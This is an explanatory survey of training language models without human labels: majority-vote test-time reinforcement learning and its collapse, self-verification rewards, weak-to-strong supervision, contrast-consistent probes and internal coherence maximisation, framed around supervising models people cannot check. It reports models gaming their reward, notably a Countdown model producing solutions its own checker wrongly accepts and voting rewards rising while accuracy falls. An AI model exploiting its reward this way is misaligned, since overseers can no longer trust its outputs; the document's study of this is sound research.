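He et al. saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO. Majority voting at first matched or beat training on true answers on three competition tests, but later the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. More votes made this worse. The model collapsed within 180 updates with 32 attempts per problem and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for the whole pass through the data with eight or fewer. More votes give a steadier label, as Wang et al.'s bound implies, but a steadier label also pushes the model harder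 in the same direction. In Wang et al.'s experiment, on only 83 AMC problems, more votes made training more stable, so the effect may depend on the size of the training set.

In a study of seven models, He and colleagues found that models which took longer to collapse under majority voting gained more from ordinary training on true answers. Collapse came after 14 to 195 updates, and they counted a model as collapsed when fewer than 1% of its rewards were correct. They recommend time to collapse as a test that takes few resources and that they say needs no labels, but they define the share of correct rewards by comparison with the true answers.

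### Small training sets and wrong votes

Test-time training may avoid collapse because test sets are small. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B on random subsets of DAPO, using 32 problems per update for 600 updates. The model stayed stable on subsets of 32 or 128 problems. On subsets of 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. Repeating the three smallest sizes with three random seeds gave the same result.

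Six hundred updates with 32 problems each make 19,200 visits. That is 600 visits per problem for a set of 32 problems, but only about 1.2 per problem for a set of 16,384. The sharpening theorem describes repeated training on the same problem, so it can't by itself explain why the large set caused the collapse. The damage in that case must have spread through parameters that the problems share.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems is stable because the model soon settles on one answer for each problem. Every reward then equals the average, so the update no longer changes the model. A large set keeps supplying new problems on which the model's attempts disagree, and the easiest way to make them agree is to give the same answer to every problem.

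Training on a small set can still fail. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was under 1%. Its most common answers were almost all wrong. During training, agreement among its attempts rose towards 100% while its accuracy fell to zero.

He and colleagues also chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and appeared in more than 40% of 64 attempts. At a few early training steps, the most common answer was right on one or two of these problems, and after 100 steps it was right on none. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved, but the model was a base model, so some of that gain may have come from learning the answer format. The experiment shows that training on wrong answers need not destroy a model's other abilities, but it is weaker evidence that such training improves mathematical ability.

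### When errors cancel across a batch

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) proposed a more general explanation of why wrong votes do so little harm. Each update sums the gradients from every problem in a batch. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore barely affects its own problem, and the harm depends on whether the wrong labels all push the model in the same direction.

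Errors in unrelated directions mostly cancel. A hundred of them add up to about ten times the size of one, while a hundred errors in the same direction add up to a hundred times. Wilson and colleagues call the part of the voting update that points away from the true-label update misdirection. Relative to the size of the true-label update, its size R satisfies

R² = ε · (s_e²/s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

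Here B is the number of problems and ε is the share with a wrong vote. The typical size of one problem's error is s_e, and the typical size of its true-label push is s_g. Across problems, ρ_e measures how closely the errors align, and ρ_g measures how closely the true-label pushes align.

This example uses ε = 0.3, equal sizes, and ρ_g = 0.022, the alignment Wilson and colleagues measured on problems where the model's most common answer was correct. If the errors are unrelated, R falls from 0.21 for a batch of 256 problems to 0.02 for a batch of 25,600. If the errors align as closely as the true pushes do, R falls only from 0.35 to 0.30.

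Majority-vote errors were about as unrelated as those of a random reward. Wilson and colleagues then estimated the cosine between the average update from each reward and the average update from true labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Estimation error can push the estimate slightly above 1. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B.

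| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True rewards, some flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True rewards, more flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

For majority voting, the cosine was between 0.99 and 1.02 on all five models tested. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the update also raised the expected true reward on 82% of the problems where the majority vote was wrong. Nearly all of that improvement came from the other problems in the batch. This cannot fully explain He and colleagues' experiment with 32 wrong votes, which had hardly any correctly labelled problems to outweigh the wrongly labelled ones.

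Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B for 20 updates with each reward. On 66 hard problems outside the training set that the original model's vote got wrong, training with the voting reward corrected 13, about three times as many as fresh sampling would have changed by chance. On MATH-500, single-attempt accuracy rose by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of a vote among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true answers. In this experiment, the voting reward mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have given by a vote.

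Twenty updates are too few to say much about collapse. Over the nine updates that Wilson and colleagues compared, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. A habit such as ending every response with the same answer causes errors in the same direction on every problem, so their theory would predict harm from it at any batch size. Common misconceptions would have the same effect.

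### Results across models and subjects

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues compared TTRL with other methods on five models and six tests. All the models were instruction-tuned, which removes most of the gain from learning the answer format. They scored each model at the end of a fixed training budget rather than at its best point, because finding that point requires labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the original model and after TTRL. The last column covers the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, which has 1,351 multiple-choice questions.

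| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7 → 62.3 | 0.8 → collapse | 24.1 → 23.5 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 → 70.9 | 2.4 → 3.3 | 29.6 → 28.8 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0 → 79.5 | 6.1 → 17.4 | 34.3 → 36.9 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2 → 77.9 | 8.0 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 28.4 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3 → 57.4 | 0.3 → collapse | 26.4 → 27.9 | 43.5 → collapse |

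Every model improved on MATH-500, but the Qwen models gained only 5 to 12 points, well below the 20 to 40 that Zuo and colleagues reported for base models. The changes on GPQA were at most three points, or about five questions. On the MMLU-Pro questions, the two models that started above 55% improved, and the three that started lower got worse. Starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the results, because Llama-3.2-3B started at 40% on MATH-500 and gained 17 points. Multiple-choice questions also have fewer possible wrong answers than open numerical questions, so wrong answers can spread out less.

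Chart reading gives a clearer case of harm. Khanbayov and Kurban (*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, 2026) generated charts from known data, so every question had an exact answer. They drew each dataset in eight styles, varying features such as the plotting library, colours and fonts, and used the model's most common answer across the eight drawings as the training label. Fine-tuning on these labels lowered accuracy in all five runs, though the size of the drop varied widely. Kaya and colleagues had earlier reported gains from a similar method on nine sets of benchmarks with natural images.

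Khanbayov and Kurban explain the difference by how widely a model's wrong answers are spread. Let w be the share of the most popular wrong answer and P(a*) the share of the right one. The errors are diffuse at level L if

w ≤ (1 − P(a*)) / L

If a wrong answer wins the vote, its share w is at most 1/L. Given enough samples, agreement above 1/L therefore implies that the right answer has won. Agreement above half is enough when L is 2, but no level is enough when L is 1, because the model makes a single systematic mistake. On chart questions that the models' votes got wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, so agreement would have to exceed roughly 67% to 75% to imply a right answer.

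Measuring L requires questions with known answers, and training on the vote changes L. Rewarding agreement increases the most common answer's share of the vote, so when that answer is wrong, the errors become more concentrated. A threshold that was safe before training may therefore be unsafe afterwards.

### What each remedy adds

Many remedies use the same votes more carefully. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses the most common answer as a label only if it meets a strict standard of agreement, and also labels some answers as ones to avoid. Wang and colleagues' method makes smaller updates on problems where the vote was close, and it matched or beat the best rival method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. These changes reduce the damage from small samples and weak majorities, but they can't detect a wrong answer that most attempts share.

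Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent collapse.

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a labelled 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems. The peak came at almost the same point on every test set, so a small labelled sample was enough to find it.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, choosing those with the strongest majorities. This needs no labels, and it delayed the collapse through three passes and gave results comparable to training on all of DAPO with true answers.
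- They took the votes from the original model and never updated them. Training was then stable and about as accurate as with fresh votes.

Wilson and colleagues report a drawback of frozen votes. Labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on them reproduced far less of the update that true labels would give. Both findings may hold, since one concerns accuracy over a full run and the other concerns the content of an update.

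Asking a question in different words adds a little information, because an answer that depends on the phrasing may lose votes. A method called Co-Reward votes across rephrased questions, but in Wang and colleagues' tests it beat plain TTRL in only two of the 30 combinations.

A second model's votes help more if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose one model answers 15 in six attempts and 12 in four, while another answers 12 in eight attempts and 15 in two. Their combined votes favour 12 by 12 to 8. RLCCF, a method from He and colleagues, pools votes from several models and gives more weight to models that answer more consistently. This can backfire when a model is consistently wrong. If one model wrongly answers 15 in all ten attempts, and two others each answer 12 in six attempts and give scattered answers in the rest, a plain count favours 12 by 12 votes to 10. But if each model's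 votes are multiplied by the size of its largest group of matching answers, 15 scores 100 and 12 scores 72. Models that learned from similar text may also share a misconception, in which case adding more of them only increases confidence in the wrong answer.

Running a calculation with a tool gives a result that does not come from the model's probabilities. Wilson and colleagues cite 2026 work by Liao and colleagues that adds tool verification to test-time reinforcement learning. If a model gets 15 because of an arithmetic error, running the calculation as a program exposes the error, no matter how many attempts repeated it. If the model set up the wrong equation, the program does not catch the mistake, because it only solves the equation it is given.

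Some answers can be checked without solving the problem a second way. He et al. give the example of integration, where finding the formula is hard but testing a proposed one takes only numerical evaluation at a few points. Similarly, a computer can run code against tests, and the proof checker Lean can verify a formal proof. These checks do not become less reliable as the model becomes more confident.

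He and colleagues ran their own experiment on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 4 and 6 can make 94 as 25 × 4 − 6. They trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. A program can check any solution by evaluating the expression, but He and colleagues used it for comparison. In the main test, the reward was the model's own verdict on its solution, given in response to a prompt that listed what to check. The model was still judging itself, but checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

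This reward gave higher accuracy than rewarding the average log probability of the tokens, but the model could still exploit it. Around update 200, the model began to find solutions that its own checking wrongly accepted, and the share of correct verdicts dropped. The share then recovered and stayed above half, while the true success rate kept rising. The quality of the checker also mattered. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% and passed 80% with either of two checking prompts, whereas the base model of the same size learned with only one of them.

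## Using a model's own judgement where people cannot supply labels

Most of the methods so far do without labels because labels are slow or expensive to collect. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, also want to do without them because they expect future models to do work that people cannot check. The usual way to shape a model's behaviour is to reward the answers that human raters prefer, which works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Raters could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

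Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write that human evaluation costs more as a model's reasoning gets longer, and that raters may need a model's help to find errors in it. They also warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and reward exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

If people cannot supply reliable labels, part of the training signal has to come from the model itself. A model trained on vast amounts of text may already represent the right answer, in which case training only has to bring it out. But the model also represents many other things, including what various people would say, so the signal in any such method may pick out whatever the model represents most readily instead of what is true.

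### A strong model with a weak supervisor

Burns and colleagues studied the problem by putting a small model in the place of the human supervisor.

1. They trained a small language model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, and a much larger pretrained model, the student, trained on those labels.
3. For comparison, they trained the same large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

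They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 0.5. Later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same measure.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, converted to balanced yes-or-no questions, students trained only on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. On predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered about 10%.

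To improve on this, they added a confidence term to the loss:

L = (1 − α) CE(f, f_w) + α CE(f, f̂)

Here CE is the cross-entropy, f is the student's probability of "yes", and f_w is the supervisor's. The student's own prediction, turned into a hard label, is f̂, which is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold changes from batch to batch so that exactly half of each batch gets a 1. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

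The loss is equivalent to training on a single target, (1 − α) f_w + α f̂. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the supervisor gives it 0.3. Training on the supervisor's label alone gives a gradient of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on the student's score, which pushes it strongly towards "no". With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825 and the gradient shrinks to 0.075, so the student can keep its answer.

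With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small, and it did not help much on datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels. The balanced threshold is practical only when there are few classes. For chess, the best method was training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before.

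Burns and colleagues also tried adding plain entropy to the loss, which helped in early experiments that trained only a final layer, but generally less than the hard labels did. They had negative results with such losses when the classes were very unbalanced. Although the students never trained on true labels, they used true labels many times to compare methods. To limit the effect of this, Burns and colleagues set aside the largest model and about half of the language tasks.

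### When the student should disagree

The confidence term works if the student's errors differ from the supervisor's and the student is more often right when they disagree. There is some evidence that this happened. Without the term, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Adding the term reduced agreement, mainly on examples the supervisors got wrong.

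The arithmetic is the same when the supervisor is right and the student is wrong. If the correct answer is "no" and the student gives "yes" 0.6, training toward a target of 0.825 raises that probability further. With α at 0.75, any example whose hard label is "yes" has a target of at least 0.75, whatever the supervisor's label. The supervisor can therefore change an answer directly only while α is below 0.5, which for the largest students is roughly the first 13% of training. After that, the supervisor's labels affect an answer mostly through training on other examples. If the student is making the same mistake on many similar examples by then, the mistake is likely to remain.

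The kind of error in the weak labels matters too. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The student became far more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but did little better than its supervisor when the same share of labels was wrong in a way the student could predict perfectly. This matches the earlier comparison between scattered errors and errors concentrated on small white dogs.

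They then made the supervisor's mistakes as easy to copy as possible, by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's answer.

| Average PGR | Weak labels only | With the confidence term |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | about 0.2 | about 0.8 |
| Supervisor's answer in the prompt | 0.002 | 0.046 |

The term still helped on several tasks, but its average benefit almost disappeared. This is a serious limitation, because a very capable model may be good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. The students in the main experiments had not learned to predict small models' answers during pretraining, so they may have found it easier to ignore their supervisors' errors. They had also read a great deal of human text about tasks like these, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out.

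*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), a follow-up, found a smaller effect, with the confidence term only slightly improving students from the GPT-2 series on a test of harmlessness. Reversing the roles of prediction and target in the cross-entropy gave consistently better students. The experiment used much smaller models and a weight of 0.2, so it does not contradict the earlier result, which appeared only when the gap between student and supervisor was large.

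### A statement and its negation

The weak supervisor's labels still specify the task for the student. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried to do without a supervisor in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), leaves the language model unchanged and searches for the answer in its activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text.

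1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call these x⁺ and x⁻.
2. Run both through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". This removes the obvious difference between them, the last word.
4. Train a small classifier, called a probe, that turns the activations for a text into a probability p that the text is true.

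The probe trains without labels. For each question its loss is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises a probe when its probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 avoids that penalty, so the second term penalises indecision, much as entropy does. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The first term is still needed, because a probe that gives both statements a probability of 0 would make the second term zero.

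Burns and colleagues averaged the results over five models and ten sets of questions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The language model's own answers, balanced to half "yes" and half "no" | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Top principal component of the activation differences | 70.1% |
| Probe trained on true labels | 83.7% |

The principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, did almost as well as CCS even though it does not use consistency. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is salient in a model's activations. A probe trained on one kind of question also usually worked on others, which suggests that what it learned was not specific to one dataset.

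In another test, they put absurdly wrong answers to other questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%. Correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the wrong answers.

CCS divides statements into two groups but does not determine which group is true. As with entropy, swapping the names "true" and "false" leaves the loss of a consistent probe unchanged. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy under whichever naming scored better, which uses one bit of information from the true labels. They suggest identifying the false group without labels by joining two statements that have opposite truth values with "and". The joined statement is always false, so the group it falls in must be the false one. This works only if the model represents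 combined statements correctly.

### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that naming the groups is the smaller problem. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

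because h is either 0 or 1. That is the lowest possible loss, so a probe that counts words is as good by this measure as one that detects truth.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a version for imperfect probes. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 for a question and we replace these with 0.1 and 0.8, the answer flips but the consistency term is still 0.01. The original second term changes, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. They correct this asymmetry by including 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) in the minimum, so that this term stays the same too. We can flip the answers to any set of questions this way, so for any probe, there is another with the same loss that gives whatever answers we choose.

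The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training finds them. A real probe is a simple function of the activations and cannot compute every feature, so what it learns depends on which features are easy to read from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distracting features to a task in which Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative.

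In one experiment, the word "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. Principal components and clustering mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values. In another experiment, each prompt included a statement that an expert called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained on true labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations did contain that information.

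Alice's influence could also be less explicit. In a test on the topics of short texts, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies. Nearly half the CCS probes then matched her wrong answers on texts about companies but classified the other topics fairly well. Principal components and clustering remained accurate in this test. Probes on instruction-tuned models were harder to mislead, and for one model the prompt had to include Alice's opinion several times before the probes followed it.

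The experimenters planted these features, and few real datasets contain anything as blatant as "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues also allow that the probe may not track Alice's opinion, but only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in it matches the one at the end of the prompt. Their general objection still holds, because changing only the instructions in the prompt changed the methods' accuracy on an ordinary test of common misconceptions, and the loss does not determine which instructions are right.

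Burns suggested in 2022 that only a few features would look like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because training a model to predict internet text rewards it for representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent, so adding more consistency rules would not exclude them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the subtraction step, which removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, their wording. This helps only if the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

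### Labels that predict one another

A 2025 method asks for much more than consistency between two statements. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It searches for a complete set of labels in which the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. The score of a labelled set D is

U(D) = α Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

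The sum measures mutual predictability. P is the probability the model gives to label y_i for example x_i after reading the other examples and their labels. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Consistency requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, which leaves four possible labellings. The labelling that favours both honesty and correct code scores highest, because the model links the two through a single concept of harmlessness and assigns "true" a higher probability than "false" for the claims that favour them.

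Checking every labelling of thousands of examples is impossible, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to eight examples.
2. Pick another example, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the current set.
3. Fix any contradictions, choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score U rises. If it falls by an amount d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
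5. Repeat from step 2, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

The search sometimes accepts a worse score, which lets it escape early mistakes. T starts at 10, so the search accepts a fall of 2 in the score 82% of the time. By step 2,560, it does so about 17% of the time.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels. The table gives the models' accuracy, in per cent, on four tasks: checking solutions to school mathematics problems, recognising true answers to questions that invite misconceptions, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and telling which of two blog posts a man wrote.

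| Labels used for training | Mathematics | Misconceptions | Helpfulness | Blog author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – | 80.5 |
| Crowdsourced human labels | – | – | 65.5 | – |
| GPT-4o's majority vote | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |

ICM came within about a point of the reference labels. On helpfulness, it beat human labels by 2.5 points, or about 23 of the 933 test pairs. The human training labels there came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels were the majority vote of four people, so ICM was not compared with the best available human labels. On the blogs, five human annotators averaged 60%, well below the model's accuracy with ICM. Wen and colleagues also ran CCS on three of the tasks, and ICM beat it by a large margin even though they scored each CCS probe by whichever of its two possible label assignments was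 more accurate.

They also tried ICM at a larger scale, using the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses. They used the labels to train a reward model (a model that scores answers), then trained an assistant on its scores. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding. Another reward model, built from Claude 4 Opus, judged both assistants, so these results do not come directly from people or from checked answers.

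### What coherence depends on

ICM can take a shortcut like those described earlier and give every example the same label, because identical labels are easy to predict from one another. When Wen and colleagues removed the contradiction count, the search almost always ended this way on the helpfulness task but rarely on the misconceptions task. Starting the search from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, since later steps could correct them.

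When Wen and colleagues randomly flipped reference labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, the results were substantially worse than with ICM's labels. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's existing concept better. Burns and colleagues had found random errors harmless, but they compared them with errors from a different, weaker model. A model's own errors may do little damage when the aim is to bring out a concept it already has, but they will not make that concept more accurate.

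ICM fails if the model has no reason to find the wanted concept. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked ICM to judge which of two poems was better, and it did no better than guessing. No unsupervised method could have succeeded, because nothing in the task indicated that the sun mattered. This experiment does not test the harder case, where the wanted concept competes with a more prominent one, as the sentiment of a review competed with Alice's opinion. The misconceptions task comes closest to testing that case. On it, the largest Llama model got nearly the same result with ICM as with reference labels, but an 8-billion-parameter version fell moderately short.

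Wen and colleagues could not rule out that Llama had seen the public test questions, because its training text is not available. The preference data for the Claude assistant, however, was certainly not in Claude's pretraining text.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that ICM, repeated self-training and debate between models all maximise, exactly or approximately, the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to all the answers. The paper calls this coherence. A more probable set of answers has a shorter description, so maximising coherence favours the explanation that is simplest under the pretrained model.

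Mutual predictability only approximates this. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to labelling two related statements both true, 0.1 to labelling both false, and 0 to giving them different labels. Coherence favours "true" by nine to one, but mutual predictability is the same for both options, because each label is certain given the other.

The main theorem in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* is that such methods succeed when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that produced the data. This condition plausibly holds for school mathematics. But if most of what a model has read about a question is mistaken, the most coherent set of answers may repeat the mistake.

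### Truth and what people would say

One response is to make the wanted concept more prominent before looking for it. In the weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, ignoring which answers people had preferred. This raised the PGR on predicting those preferences by 10 to 20 points. Training on weak labels also made the correct labels easier to read from the student's activations. A linear probe trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy on the original student and 78% on a student first trained on weak labels, compared with 82% when the whole student was trained on true labels.

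These steps can make a topic more prominent without separating the truth about it from human opinion. If experts can answer 1,000 questions reliably but find another 100 too hard, a student that gives the true answer and a student that predicts the experts' answers will agree on all 1,000. They differ only on the other 100, where nobody can mark the answers, so more labels on questions the experts can answer cannot distinguish them. Checking for consistency does not reliably distinguish them either, since expert opinion may be as consistent as the truth.

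Researchers get around this by testing on questions whose answers they know but the supervisor does not. Burns and colleagues did this by using small models as supervisors, and Wen and colleagues by using blog posts whose authors had reported their gender. Such tests can show that a method copies its supervisor or follows a planted opinion. They are weaker evidence about harder questions, where a model may represent human opinion much more prominently than the correct answer.
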